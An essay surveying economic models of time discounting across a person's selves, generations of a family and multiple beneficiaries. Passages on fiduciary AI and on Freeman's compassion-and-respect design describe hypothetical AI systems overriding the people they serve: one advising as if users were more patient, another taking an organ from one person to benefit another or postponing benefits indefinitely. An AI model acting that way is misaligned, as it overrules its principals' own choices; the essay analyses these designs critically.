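Pigou anticipated this in a passage from *The Economics of Welfare* that Caplin and Leahy quote. He argued that replacing a present pleasure with an equal future one need not cause any dissatisfaction overall, because it frustrates a man's wish this year to consume this year but satisfies his wish next year to consume then.

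The argument can change what an agent should do for the beneficiary who prefers 100 units now to 150 in ten years. At 8% a year, the present self values the later benefit at about 69 units, so would lose about 31 by waiting. The later self values it at the full 150. If the later self places no value on past benefits, the agent should wait as long as that self's view gets at least about a fifth as much weight as the present self's. If the later self also discounts past benefits at 8%, the threshold rises to about 29%. An agent could therefore accept the beneficiary's 8% rate, give the present self's view three times as much weight as the later self's, and still choose the later benefit.

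A longer life produces more extreme weights. The table shows the weights, relative to the first period, for a life of eleven periods in which every self counts equally and each discounts the future by 10% a period.

| How each self weights the past | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 10% less for each period | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 11% more for each period | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

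In the second row, the middle of life gets the most weight because it is close to the largest number of selves. In the first row, an agent would have to treat a unit of welfare in old age as worth almost seven units in youth, which few people, young or old, would accept.

Giving later selves much less weight than the present self avoids that result. Suppose people care nothing about the past and discount the future by 5% a year. Caplin and Leahy show that a planner who gives the present self full weight, and the self in each later year 5% of that weight, will be temporally neutral within a life, valuing welfare equally at every date. The planner can also keep to the plan as time passes, whereas one who used other weights and stopped counting past selves might want to revise it.

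*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a more minimal argument against using the younger self's view alone. Suppose one plan provides 9 units in the first period only, and another provides 10 units in the second period only. With d at 0.9, the younger self is indifferent between them. An older self who doesn't care about the past strictly prefers the second plan, so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. But an agent who consults only the younger self must judge the plans equally good. The argument is hard to reject if the older self's view counts at all, though it shows only that this view should break ties.

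To go further, an agent needs a common scale for the two selves. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives each self a score of 1 for the best life available and 0 for the worst, then adds the scores. This can favour later periods even more than Caplin and Leahy's equal weighting does. Suppose the person has a fixed sum to spend over the two periods, welfare in each period is the square root of the spending, d is 0.9 and the past counts for nothing. The later period then gets about 2.2 times the weight of the earlier one, instead of 1.9. The younger self's best possible total is higher because it has two periods ahead, so each unit of welfare adds less to its score. The paper attributes the rising weights to its assumption that people are indifferent to their past, and leaves open whether that is plausible.

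### Objections to counting later selves

Caplin and Leahy's method treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate parties who each have a claim on the planner, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. If Ana gives up 100 units so that Ben can have 150, nothing makes up for Ana's loss. But when one beneficiary waits ten years, the same person gives up the 100 and receives the 150. It is odd to call people dictators for deciding about their own retirement. If the selves were separate parties, it would also be hard to explain why a promise made at 20 should still bind that person at 40.

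An agent can accept the conclusion without believing in separate selves by treating the older person's view as further evidence about what is good for the same person. Caplin and Leahy suggest something close to this when they ask whether the young saver or the retired person should speak for an individual in a decision about pensions. Each knows something that the other is likely to neglect.

The strength of that evidence depends on why people care about the past and future. Caplin and Leahy distinguish two answers, which they trace to Jevons and the economist Paul Samuelson. Jevons thought the future matters to us now because we enjoy looking forward to it. If a holiday next year gives someone 100 units of pleasure then and 90 units of anticipation now, it gives 190 in total. The weight of 1.9 in the two-period example is then a count of pleasures, and nobody has to settle whether selves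 have claims. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2024), in *Past and Future*, similarly let memories of past consumption contribute to a person's current well-being. But a discount factor is a poor measure of such feelings, because a worker may value a pension at 90% of its future worth without getting any pleasure from it today.

On Samuelson's view, only present consumption gives pleasure, and a person's valuation of the future is a decision about how to share resources between dates. Adding the selves' valuations then means averaging decisions that each favour the date on which the person makes them. It isn't clear why an agent should average these biases instead of ignoring them. Kahneman and two colleagues argued that a planner should disregard the person's valuations and look only at the pleasure in each period, which would give every period equal weight. Caplin and Leahy object that this separates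 policy from the choices people actually make, and it would certainly overrule the beneficiary at every age. Still, on Samuelson's view, Kahneman's proposal seems more principled than averaging, because the average depends on how quickly people lose interest in their own past.

Even if a person's earlier and later selves deserve separate weights, the argument doesn't show that the weights should be equal, and Caplin and Leahy don't insist that they should be. They show that any positive weight on later selves makes the plan more patient, unless people already value the past enough for the selves to agree. An agent who uses the beneficiary's 8% rate can infer that any adjustment should be downward, but not whether to go to 7% or to zero.

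The beneficiary may also have made part of the adjustment already. In *Backward Discounting*, Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017) assume that people care about their future selves as well as their future consumption. A 30-year-old who saves for old age is then saving partly for the 70-year-old who will look back on the whole of life. Suppose the 30-year-old gives equal weight to the views of those two selves, and each discounts both past and future at 2% a year. Their combined view discounts the coming year at only about 0.8%. It gives the years around age 50 equal weight, because there the younger self's preference for earlier consumption cancels the older self's preference for later consumption. On reaching 50, however, the person again discounts the coming year, at about 0.4%. Concern for a later self can therefore produce something like present bias on its own. An agent who mistook the 0.8%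 for the view of the present self alone and adjusted it for the 70-year-old would also count the 70-year-old twice.

The same theory gives another explanation of why parents are often more patient on their children's behalf than the children would like. A parent who tries to please the child's future adult self gives less weight to the early years than the child does. This can happen even when parent and child have the same temperament.

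Whatever the weights, the younger, present self sees any compromise as worse than the plan they prefer, and only they can agree to the change or refuse it. Pigou weighs this year's disappointment against next year's satisfaction, but the disappointment remains. An agent who makes the beneficiary wait for the 150 denies them something they want now for the sake of an opinion they don't yet hold.

Agents may even have selfish reasons to side with the later self. Ray and colleagues describe a client who hires a manager to look after their business for some years and then writes the manager a reference. If the client remembers recent results best, the manager has a reason to hold back income until the last few years. Caplin and Leahy similarly note that politicians who want to be re-elected should care how voters will feel at the next election, not how they feel today. Caplin and Leahy see this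 as a hopeful sign for far-sighted policy, but the manager's case shows that an agent can favour the later self without having the person's good in mind.

Caplin and Leahy soften the loss by separating what would be best from who should decide. They treat consumer sovereignty as a conclusion about when people make better decisions than planners, not as an axiom, and they prefer incentives to orders. If savings earn 5%, a government that wanted someone with an 8% discount rate to save like a person with no time preference would have to raise their return to about 13.4%, but the person would still be free to spend the money. A private agent could do the same on a small scale by offering the beneficiary a bonus for waiting, if someone is willing to pay for it.

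### Computer systems with a duty to their users

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer, doctor or trustee, whom the law requires to act with loyalty and care towards their principal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building AI systems whose operators have such duties. The procedure requires designers to ask whether the system discounts future benefits, and by how much.

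Lawyers interpret loyalty in two ways. On the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the principal's instructions, while on the best-interests model it uses its own judgment to serve the principal. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for AI, because users can't foresee everything a complex system will do and so can't give it complete instructions. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. Obedience has a further problem when the user's preferences are inconsistent, because last week the user said to wait for the 12 and today the user says to hand over the 10.

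Observing the user's behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Some AI systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. The designer must either assume a discount rate or estimate one along with the person's goals. Benthall and Shekman warn that because people don't discount at a constant rate, a rate fitted to their behaviour may be a product of the method rather than one the user actually holds. They also imagine a social media company on trial for harming its users with an addictive service. The company argues that engagement showed what users were interested in. A court might reject this defence as negligent if research on addiction and wellbeing showed that engagement was a bad measure of users' interests. In that case, the company would in effect have been serving the self who prefers the immediate reward.

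Benthall and Shekman think a fiduciary could help by advising people in ways that correct such inconsistencies. They cite Julia Puaschunder, who argues that a fiduciary handling people's data may have a duty to be more rational than its principals, or even more patient. In their own version, the system learns what the user values by assuming one level of patience, then recommends what the user should do if they were more patient. For example, a system might work out that a user discounts at 8% a year and then advise them as if they discounted at 3%. If the choice were between 100 units now and 150 in ten years, the user would prefer the 100, but the system would value the 150 at about 112 today and recommend waiting.

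A system might correct a user's discounting in two ways, and each needs a different defence. Ignoring the extra weight the user puts on the present can be justified by the user's own earlier plan, but replacing a steady 8% discount rate with 3% needs something like Caplin and Leahy's argument about later selves, or a moral judgement by the system's designer. The second correction is easier to defend as advice than as a rule the system enforces, because the user can reject advice.

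Sometimes the law sets a standard, so the designer doesn't have to choose. The prudent investor rule in American trust law directs trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory, the standard account of how to balance risk and return. A trustee who follows the rule doesn't have to investigate each beneficiary's wishes. Benthall and Shekman suggest that lawmakers could define users' interests in a similar way, but they add that such standards may let designers ignore important differences between users. A single legal level of patience would have the same drawback, because it would treat someone who regrets taking the 10 every evening the same as someone who never does.

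## How caring about others changes the weight given to each date

An agent who wants someone's life to go well can end up with weights that match neither the agent's discount rate nor the beneficiary's. Altruistic utility is any objective that rises when other people's welfare rises, and an agent with one beneficiary has at least three versions to choose from:

- The agent can add up the person's momentary welfare in each year, discounted at the agent's own factor γ. Year n then gets a weight of γ^n.
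- The agent can maximize the person's forward-looking wellbeing today, which is deference. Year n gets β^n, where β is the beneficiary's yearly discount factor (not the extra factor in the model of present bias).
- The agent can add up the person's forward-looking wellbeing at every date, again discounted at γ.

The last of these sounds the most caring, because it takes the person's own view of their life seriously this year, next year and every year after. It also has the strangest weights. Suppose γ is 0.95 and β is 0.90. One unit of momentary welfare in year 2 adds 1 to the person's wellbeing in year 2, 0.90 to their wellbeing in year 1 and 0.81 to their wellbeing today. The agent discounts these amounts by two years, one year and nothing, which gives 0.9025 + 0.855 + 0.81, or about 2.57. A unit in year n produces n + 1 such terms:

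γ^n + γ^(n−1)·β + … + γ·β^(n−1) + β^n = (γ^(n+1) − β^(n+1)) / (γ − β)

To check the formula, multiply the left-hand side by γ − β. Everything cancels except the first and last terms.

| Year | Momentary welfare (γ^n) | Wellbeing today (β^n) | Wellbeing at every date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 1.4 |

The weights in the last column rise until year 12, when a unit of welfare counts about 5.2 times as much as a unit today, and they don't fall below 1 until year 57. In the long run they shrink by about 5% a year, the agent's own rate, because 0.90^n shrinks faster than 0.95^n and becomes negligible. If the beneficiary were more patient than the agent, the weights would eventually shrink at the beneficiary's rate instead, so the long-run discount rate is always the lower of the agent's and the beneficiary's rates.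 If the two factors are equal, the weight on year n is (n + 1)·β^n, which also rises at first when β is above one half.

In the choice between 100 units now and 150 in ten years, the later benefit is worth 136 at the agent's discount rate of 1% and 69 at the beneficiary's rate of 8%. An agent who adds up the beneficiary's wellbeing at every date values the later benefit at about 1,093. That agent would choose to give the beneficiary 14 units in ten years rather than 100 today.

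The agent may also keep postponing a benefit and never deliver it. Suppose the factors are again 0.95 and 0.90, and the agent can provide a fixed benefit once, in any year. Both parties discount the future, so either would choose today using their own rate. But an agent who adds up wellbeing at every date chooses year 12. In year 12, an agent who counts only wellbeing from then on will face the same weights again and choose year 24.

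This happens because the sum counts a later benefit many times. In Galperti and Strulovici's example of the trip to Hawaii, the winner's wellbeing was 81, 90 and 100 in successive weeks. A friend who added these up would get 271 from a trip that provides 100 units of momentary welfare. Some of the extra 171 may be real if the winner spends the first two weeks happily looking forward to the trip, but if the 81 and the 90 only measure how much the winner would give up for it, the friend has counted the same benefit nearly three times.

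### Caring about a child who cares about a grandchild

Economists met this problem first in families. A parent who cares about a child's wellbeing, and knows that the child cares about the grandchild, already has an indirect reason to care about the grandchild. In 1974 the economist Robert Barro wrote the simplest version as a recursion, which Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, restates as:

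V_t = U_t + β·V_(t+1)

Here U_t is how well generation t's own life goes, V_t is its total wellbeing including its concern for descendants, and β is the weight each generation gives to the next one's total wellbeing. Replacing V_(t+1) with U_(t+1) + β·V_(t+2), and so on down the line, gives

V_t = U_t + β·U_(t+1) + β²·U_(t+2) + …

This is ordinary exponential discounting. It has the same form as one person's forward-looking wellbeing, with generations in place of years. People who care about nobody beyond their own children can therefore behave as if they cared about every later generation, discounted at a constant rate.

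*Discounting and Future Selves* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 2002) also proves the reverse. If someone discounts momentary welfare at a constant rate, rewriting their objective in terms of later people's total wellbeing puts all the concern on the next period and none on any period after it. For example, a grandmother who discounts at a constant rate cares about her granddaughter only because she cares about her son, whose wellbeing depends partly on his daughter's.

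Most grandmothers presumably care about their granddaughters directly, as well as through their children. Suppose a woman gives her child's wellbeing a weight of 0.45, her grandchild's 0.45², her great-grandchild's 0.45³, and so on, and all her descendants do the same. A benefit to the great-grandchild then matters to her by four routes: directly, through the child, through the grandchild, and through the child's concern for the grandchild. Each route carries a weight of 0.45³, so the total is 4 × 0.45³, or about 0.36. The number of routes doubles with each generation, so if concern for wellbeing falls as a^t, the weight on momentary welfare t generations ahead is ½(2a)^t.

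This is the present-bias model, which multiplies the weight on everything after the present by an extra one half and discounts steadily from then on. The table compares it with other patterns of concern.

| Whose wellbeing the person cares about | Weight on child's own life | Grandchild's | Great-grandchild's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child only (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| All descendants (0.45, 0.45², …) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
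| All descendants (½, ¼, ⅛, …) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Child and grandchild only (0.6, 0.36) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In the third row, concern follows genetic relatedness, which halves with each generation, yet every later generation gets the same weight. The weight halves only once, as Arrow's proposal allows. This complicates the argument from kinship, which relies on weights falling as relatives become more distant. Weights do fall if kinship determines how much we care about our descendants' own lives, but they may not fall at all if it determines how much we care about their total wellbeing, including what they feel for their own children.

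In the last row, the person gives more weight to the grandchild's life than to the child's, because a benefit to the grandchild reaches the person both directly and through the child. The agent whose weights peaked in year 12 had the same problem.

Some patterns of discounting cannot come from altruism of this kind. Suppose someone gives next year's momentary welfare a weight of 0.8 and ignores everything later. Next year's self will likewise give the year after a weight of 0.8, so caring about that self at 0.8 gives the year after a weight of 0.64. To cancel this, the person would have to give the wellbeing of the self two years ahead a weight of −0.64, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull call spite. They proved that spite never arises if the yearly discount rate stays constant or falls as the delay grows. The published version of their paper, *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers*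 (Saez-Marti and Weibull, 2005), finds that many but not all of the discounting patterns economists use are consistent with altruism.

### Present bias without weakness of will

Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, start from principles that an altruistic person's choices might satisfy. One requires consistency in how the person cares about descendants. Suppose a grandmother prefers one plan for the family to another, although her son is indifferent between them. If the son were removed from the family line and everyone after him moved one generation closer to her, she should still prefer the same plan for the others. If her choices also meet some further conditions, such as that her trade-offs between two people's consumption don't depend on a third person's, her weights must take the present-biased form.

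Suppose she gives the wellbeing of generation t a weight of g·a^t, where a measures how quickly her concern fades with each generation and g measures its overall strength. The extra factor on everything after the present is then g/(1 + g), and the steady discount factor is (1 + g)·a. If a is 0.45 and g is 1, these are 0.5 and 0.9, as in the second row of the table. Galperti and Strulovici suggest interpreting g as how vividly people imagine their descendants' wellbeing. A higher g makes people less present-biased, but if it is too high, the weights grow without limit. If g is below that level, nobody in the model would give up one unit of their own momentary welfare to give a descendant one more unit.

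The three generations can now disagree even though they all have the same values. Suppose the son could give up 10 units so that his daughter gains 12. The grandmother weighs his loss at 4.5 and her granddaughter's gain at about 4.9, so she wants him to do it. He weighs his own loss at 10 and his daughter's gain at 5.4, so he refuses. The grandmother would also refuse in his place. They disagree because she cares about her granddaughter both directly and through her son, while he cares about his daughter only directly.

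Phelps and Pollak called quasi-hyperbolic discounting imperfect altruism and constant discounting perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici reverse the labels, because constant discounting leaves no direct concern for anyone beyond the next generation. They prove that if all generations have the same preferences and care directly about descendants beyond their children, their plans cannot be consistent over time. They conclude that disagreement between generations should be normal, and that it gives a planner less reason to intervene than disagreement caused by irrationality would.

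The reversal is convincing for families but less so for a person who takes 10 units today over 12 tomorrow. Sáez-Martí and Weibull apply the mathematics to one person's successive selves, using an estimate from American data in which people multiply the value of everything after the present year by 0.55, on top of discounting by 4% a year. The same behaviour would result if people gave next year's wellbeing a weight of 0.53 and the following year's 0.23. But a weak will and a wide concern for one's later selves produce identical choices here, so an agent can't tell from the data which one it is dealing with.

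The length of a period is also a problem, because generations come in natural steps but a life doesn't naturally divide into selves of a day, a month or a year. The model gives no rule for changing the extra factor when the period changes. Sáez-Martí and Weibull note that if the period shrinks towards zero, each self has no lifespan. So an agent shouldn't treat every impulsive choice as a form of concern for the future.

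Children can also care about their parents, and this can raise the weight a parent gives to later generations' lives. In Galperti and Strulovici's example of a three-generation family, the parent gives the child's wellbeing a weight of one half and the grandchild's a quarter. If nobody cares about earlier generations, the parent gives each of their lives half the weight of the parent's own. If the descendants care about their elders just as much in return, those weights rise to 0.83 for the child's life and 0.67 for the grandchild's. They rise even though the parent's own life now affects the others' wellbeing, because a benefit to a descendant also passes back and forth between the child and the grandchild, and the parent cares about both.

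### Planners who count each generation directly

A government could follow the present generation's preferences, on the grounds that people alive now already care about their descendants. Galperti and Strulovici call this the libertarian criterion. It protects later people only to the extent that earlier people care about them.

*Inequality and Social Discounting*, by Farhi and Werning, models families in which parents care about their children and people's needs vary in ways a planner can't observe. If the planner values only the first generation's wellbeing, the efficient policy lets inequality between families grow without limit while everyone's consumption tends towards zero. If the planner also gives later generations some weight of their own, even a weight that fades over time, families recover from bad luck and nobody is trapped in misery. The planner's discount factor is then higher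 than the parents', because the planner counts a child's wellbeing both through the parents' concern and for its own sake.

The extra weight on later wellbeing can be small. Suppose people discount momentary welfare by a factor of 0.90 and a planner wants to discount it by a factor of 0.95. The planner can give the first generation's wellbeing full weight, the second's 0.05, and each later one's 5% less than the one before. The second generation's own life then gets a total weight of 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the third's gets 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.9025, as the planner wanted. Caplin and Leahy's planner made the same correction within one life by giving each later self 5% of the present self's weight. The agent whose weights peaked in year 12 gave next year's wellbeing a weight of 0.95, when 0.05 would have been enough.

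This correction works only when the planner is more patient than the people served. A less patient planner would have to put negative weights on those people's later wellbeing, which would again mean acting out of spite.

For present-biased generations, Galperti and Strulovici found one set of weights that lets the planner keep to a plan. The planner must discount each generation's wellbeing by the same factor a by which people's own concern fades. With a at 0.45 and g at 1, the weights on momentary welfare become 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The extra factor of one half disappears, leaving the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend for individuals. The standard now follows from counting every generation, which is a better defence than claiming that present bias is a mistake. But this defence depends on discounting generations by exactly a, and a planner with an independent view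 of how much later generations matter would have no reason to do so. If people instead discount at a constant rate and the planner adds up their wellbeing at that same rate, the weights on momentary welfare are (n + 1)·β^n, and the planner will want to revise the plan.

### Descendants with different values

In all these models, people assume that their descendants will value the future as they do, which Millner calls a "mother knows best" attitude. If a patient mother judges her daughter's wellbeing by assuming that the daughter is patient too, she replaces her daughter's values with her own.

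Millner's alternative is to let each person judge the next generation's wellbeing by the next generation's own standards, whatever these turn out to be. Suppose half of each generation gives the next one a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.5, and that social wellbeing is the plain average of what the two groups would report. The average factor is 0.7, so society as a whole discounts at a constant rate, with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34. Individuals do not:

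- The patient half has weights of 1, 0.9, 0.63 and 0.44, where Barro's recursion would give 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.
- The impatient half has weights of 1, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, where Barro's recursion would give 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

Each person freely chooses how much weight to give the next generation, but must then accept what that generation cares about. Because the next generation includes both groups, both groups' weights fall by 30% a generation from the second step onwards. Millner proved that something similar holds when people care directly about many later generations. Under fairly mild conditions, everyone's discount rate on momentary welfare approaches the same long-run value, however different their starting points.

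An agreed rate would be useful because, as Millner notes, a two-percentage-point disagreement about how to discount welfare can change the recommended carbon tax by a factor of about ten. He suggests that anyone who departed from the shared rate would be acting paternalistically.

The two halves agree only on the rate, however. The patient half still gives every later generation 1.8 times the weight that the impatient half does. The shared rate depends on how much each group counts in the average and on the assumption that the same mixture of views recurs in every generation. Millner's model also assumes an answer to the separate question of how to combine the rates of people who disagree.

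The charge of paternalism is also open to doubt. Overruling a daughter's view of what is good for her is paternalistic, but her view of how much her own grandchildren matter is partly a view about other people. Suppose someone believes, with Sidgwick, that a happy life counts equally whenever it is lived. Millner's rule requires that person to give distant generations less weight because the generations in between will care less about them. The distant generations could reasonably object that they had no say. Impatient descendants' indifference to later generations is no better a reason to care less about those generations than the indifference of Parfit's voters was to care less about foreigners.

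Millner's equations also apply to a single person who doesn't know what they will value later, if the group shares are treated as probabilities. A trustee could assign equal probabilities to a child growing up patient or impatient, and would then arrive at a present-biased schedule for the child without assuming that the child will ever lack self-control.

### Whether altruism should count twice

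Counting a child's welfare once for the child and again for the parent who is glad of it looks like double counting. *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden 2024) lists the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economists Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher among those who would leave concern for others, especially moral concern, out of welfare calculations. If Ana thinks Ben deserves a meal, her opinion doesn't make the meal do any more good. An agent who counted concern for others would also have to favour children whom many people love over an orphan with the same needs.

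Debraj Ray replied that parents' concern is often a feeling rather than a moral opinion. Parents take pleasure in their children's happiness and suffer when their children do, and it is hard to see why a utilitarian should ignore this pain when counting every other kind. Both sides seem right about the cases they have in mind. A father's grief is part of his own well-being, but his belief that strangers in 2150 matter affects his well-being only if it makes him happy or miserable.

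Eden argues that the dispute matters less than it seems to. Suppose each generation gives the next one's life a weight of 0.5, and a planner discounts each successive generation's wellbeing by a factor of 0.8. If the planner starts from the parents, their lives get a weight of 1 and their children's lives get 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so altruism seems to make the future more important than the present. But this leaves out the grandparents, who also care about the parents. Their wellbeing has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so their altruism adds 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 to the weight on the parents' lives, for a total of 1.625. The children's 1.3 is 0.8 times this, so the ratio between the two weights is the planner's discount factor, just as it would be without altruism.

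Eden describes all generations as "equally loved". This holds exactly if population growth is constant and the planner discounts less steeply than families do. Population growth has varied over history, but slowly enough that Eden finds only negligible effects, even under extreme assumptions about how much people care about others.

The same reasoning removes the peak in year 12. That peak arose because the agent's sum started today, so a benefit in year 12 counted in thirteen years' wellbeing and a benefit today in only one. If the beneficiary is 30 and the agent also counts their wellbeing in each of the past thirty years, when they were already looking ahead, year 12 gets about 0.60 times the weight of today, down from 5.2. Counting back indefinitely would bring it to 0.54, or γ^12, which is the weight the agent would get by discounting momentary welfare at the agent's own rate.

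Whether an agent may count the past in this way depends on whether wellbeing measures preferences or experience, a distinction Eden draws. If it measures preferences, then ignoring what the dead wanted for their children means treating that preference differently from their preferences about their own lives. If it measures experience, nothing done now can make a dead grandmother happier. Eden replies that the grandmother may have been happier while alive because she trusted later governments to keep their promises, and that a planner who could have made her a binding promise would now be carrying it out. This is a good reason to keep promises, but it applies only to what people in the past were actually led to expect.

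The peak in the weights therefore remains only if people enjoy looking forward to the benefit. If the peak reflects only a preference about timing, the agent has no reason to measure delay from today, and the peak disappears. If it reflects the experience of anticipation, a benefit in year 12 can still bring twelve years of it, while a benefit today can't add any because the past is fixed. An agent who relies on this has to show that people will anticipate the benefit, which they won't if it is a surprise.

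### A machine with compassion and respect

Tim Freeman (2007) described a design for an AI that would serve many people at once in a mailing-list message, *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*. For each person, the AI multiplies any estimated gain from its actions by that person's compassion coefficient and any estimated loss by their respect coefficient, then adds up the results.

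If the coefficients for compassion and respect are equal, the machine will take money or even an internal organ from one person, at a loss of 40 units, whenever this gives another person 50. If respect is ten times compassion, the loss counts as 400 and the machine leaves the first person alone. If respect is far higher, the machine does almost nothing, since nearly every action harms somebody slightly. Even breathing uses oxygen that others could have had. Freeman wanted a ratio high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off for having the machine, but low enough that it would still try to prevent most violent crime. He guessed about 10, and proposed to refine the number by showing the machine videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of the victims' losses and the attackers' gains.

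The coefficients settle how much each person's gains and losses count, but not when the machine should act. A correspondent, Joshua Fox, suggested exponential discounting. Freeman answered that this would cure some odd behaviour and introduce more. Suppose the machine discounts utility at 10% a year, the economy grows at 20%, and a unit of utility always costs the same number of dollars. If the machine's resources grow with the economy, then resources that would buy 100 units today will buy:

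- 120 units in one year, worth 120 / 1.10 = 109 today
- 619 units in ten years, worth 619 / 2.59 = 239 today
- 3,834 units in twenty years, worth 3,834 / 6.73 = 570 today

Each year of waiting multiplies the present value by 1.20 / 1.10, or about 1.09. The comparison is the same every year, so the machine puts off every benefit for as long as these conditions last. Freeman notes that the people it is supposed to serve "might not like that". This result depends heavily on the assumption that the price of utility is constant. If people get richer in the meantime, that price rises and the machine has less reason to wait.

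Freeman tentatively proposed that the machine work out people's time preferences along with their values. In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the blogger Peter (2007) made a related complaint about the whole design. He thought Freeman was adjusting parameters until they matched present intuitions, when the machine could learn what people want from their behaviour. But he also saw no clear account of how it would do this.

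The machine might keep waiting even if it learned people's discount rates. If they discount at 8% a year, 100 units held for a year would grow to 120, which are worth 120 / 1.08 = 111 units today, so waiting would look even better than before. With growth at 20%, the machine would give units now only to people who discount at more than 20% a year.

The machine would also have to identify which kind of utility it had learned. People's choices reveal how they value their whole future, so an estimate based on those choices is closer to forward-looking wellbeing than to momentary welfare. If the machine added up these estimates year after year and also applied its own 10% discount rate, it would discount twice and count later benefits many times, like the agent who preferred year 12. Freeman's suggestion avoids this only if the machine replaces its own discount rate with the inferred time preferences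 and counts each year's momentary welfare once.

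## When the people served have different rates

Freeman's machine would serve many people at once, so it would have to act on conflicting time preferences even if it inferred each person's correctly. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) cites a study in which individual discount rates ranged from zero to 70% a year. Even married couples have reason to differ. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years than he can, which gives her more use for savings.

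Suppose an agent serves twin sisters who share a house. Bertha discounts at 1% a year and Ada at 10%. The agent can improve the house only once, giving each sister 100 units of momentary welfare if it does the work now or 150 if it does the work in ten years. Bertha values the later benefit at about 136 units today, so she wants to wait. Ada values it at about 58, so she wants the work done now. The agent therefore can't defer to both sisters.

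The agent might value each option at each sister's own rate and then average the two valuations. A unit next year is worth 0.990 to Bertha and 0.909 to Ada. The average is 0.950, which corresponds to a discount rate of 5.3%. Over longer delays, the combined rate falls:

| Years from now | Bertha's weight | Ada's weight | Average weight | Average yearly rate so far | Rate over the following year |
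|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.386 | 0.645 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.0001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The rate falls towards 1% because Ada's weights shrink so fast. At long delays, nearly all the remaining weight is Bertha's.

Averaging in this way gives a unit of welfare today the same weight for both sisters, but it gives Bertha's future as a whole more weight than Ada's. Over an endless future, Bertha's weights add up to 101 and Ada's to 11. An agent could rescale the valuations to make these totals equal. Ada's view would then today get about nine times as much weight as Bertha's, and the first year's rate would be 9%. The rate would still eventually fall towards 1%.

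### A promise to the patient sister

Suppose the agent can give each sister 100 units now or 104 next year. At the combined rate, the 104 is worth 98.8 today, so the agent chooses the 100. If the choice is between 100 in year 50 and 104 in year 51, the options are worth 30.8 and 31.7 today, so the agent plans to wait. But if the agent weights the sisters equally again in year 50, it faces the original choice and takes the 100.

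Ada would take the 100 at any date and Bertha would always wait, so neither sister has changed her mind. Today the agent plans to side with Ada in every such choice in the next seven years, and with Bertha in every later one. This seems a fair exchange, since Ada cares mostly about the early years. But an agent that makes a new plan each year sides with Ada every time, even in the later choices it had planned to settle in Bertha's favor.

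The agent behaves like a person with present bias, although both sisters discount at constant rates. Jackson and Yariv proved that this happens whenever a planner adds up the valuations of people who have different constant rates but the same momentary utility function. If the discount factors in a large population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). An economist who fitted one set of preferences to that population would find present bias even though no one in it has any.

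### Why no constant rate will do

If the agent used 5.3% at every date, it would never reverse its plans, but it would sometimes overrule both sisters. Suppose a renovation would give each sister 10 extra units now and 120 in year 50, but take 100 from each in year 25. Ada values the plan at +1.8 because she gives little weight to the loss in year 25, and Bertha values it at +5.0 because she gives a lot of weight to the gain in year 50. At a constant 5.3% the plan is worth −8.4, so the agent would refuse it even though both sisters want it.

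Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, explain the problem with algebra. At a constant rate, the weight on a benefit two years away is the square of the weight on a benefit one year away. The sisters' average weight for one year is 0.9496, which squares to 0.9017, but their average weight for two years is 0.9034. The two figures can match only if the sisters have the same discount factor or the agent ignores one of them.

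Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers more than weighted averages. They assume that everyone judges the same stream of benefits, that each person discounts at a constant rate, and that the group's objective responds smoothly to changes in the benefits. If the objective also agrees with any unanimous preference and ranks plans the same way however far away they begin, it must use one member's discount rate. If no two members have the same rate, that member is a dictator. The theorem holds only with more than two dates. With two, there is only one trade-off for people to disagree about, and an average discount factor can meet the conditions.

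In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount rates were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that these people never had to return to an earlier plan. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have kept to it.

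### Keeping the first day's weights

Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the theorem. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency requires an agent both to keep to its plans and to treat every date afresh as "now". Someone with a constant discount rate does both. An agent that gives weight to several people with different rates can't, but it can keep to its plans if it remembers when it started.

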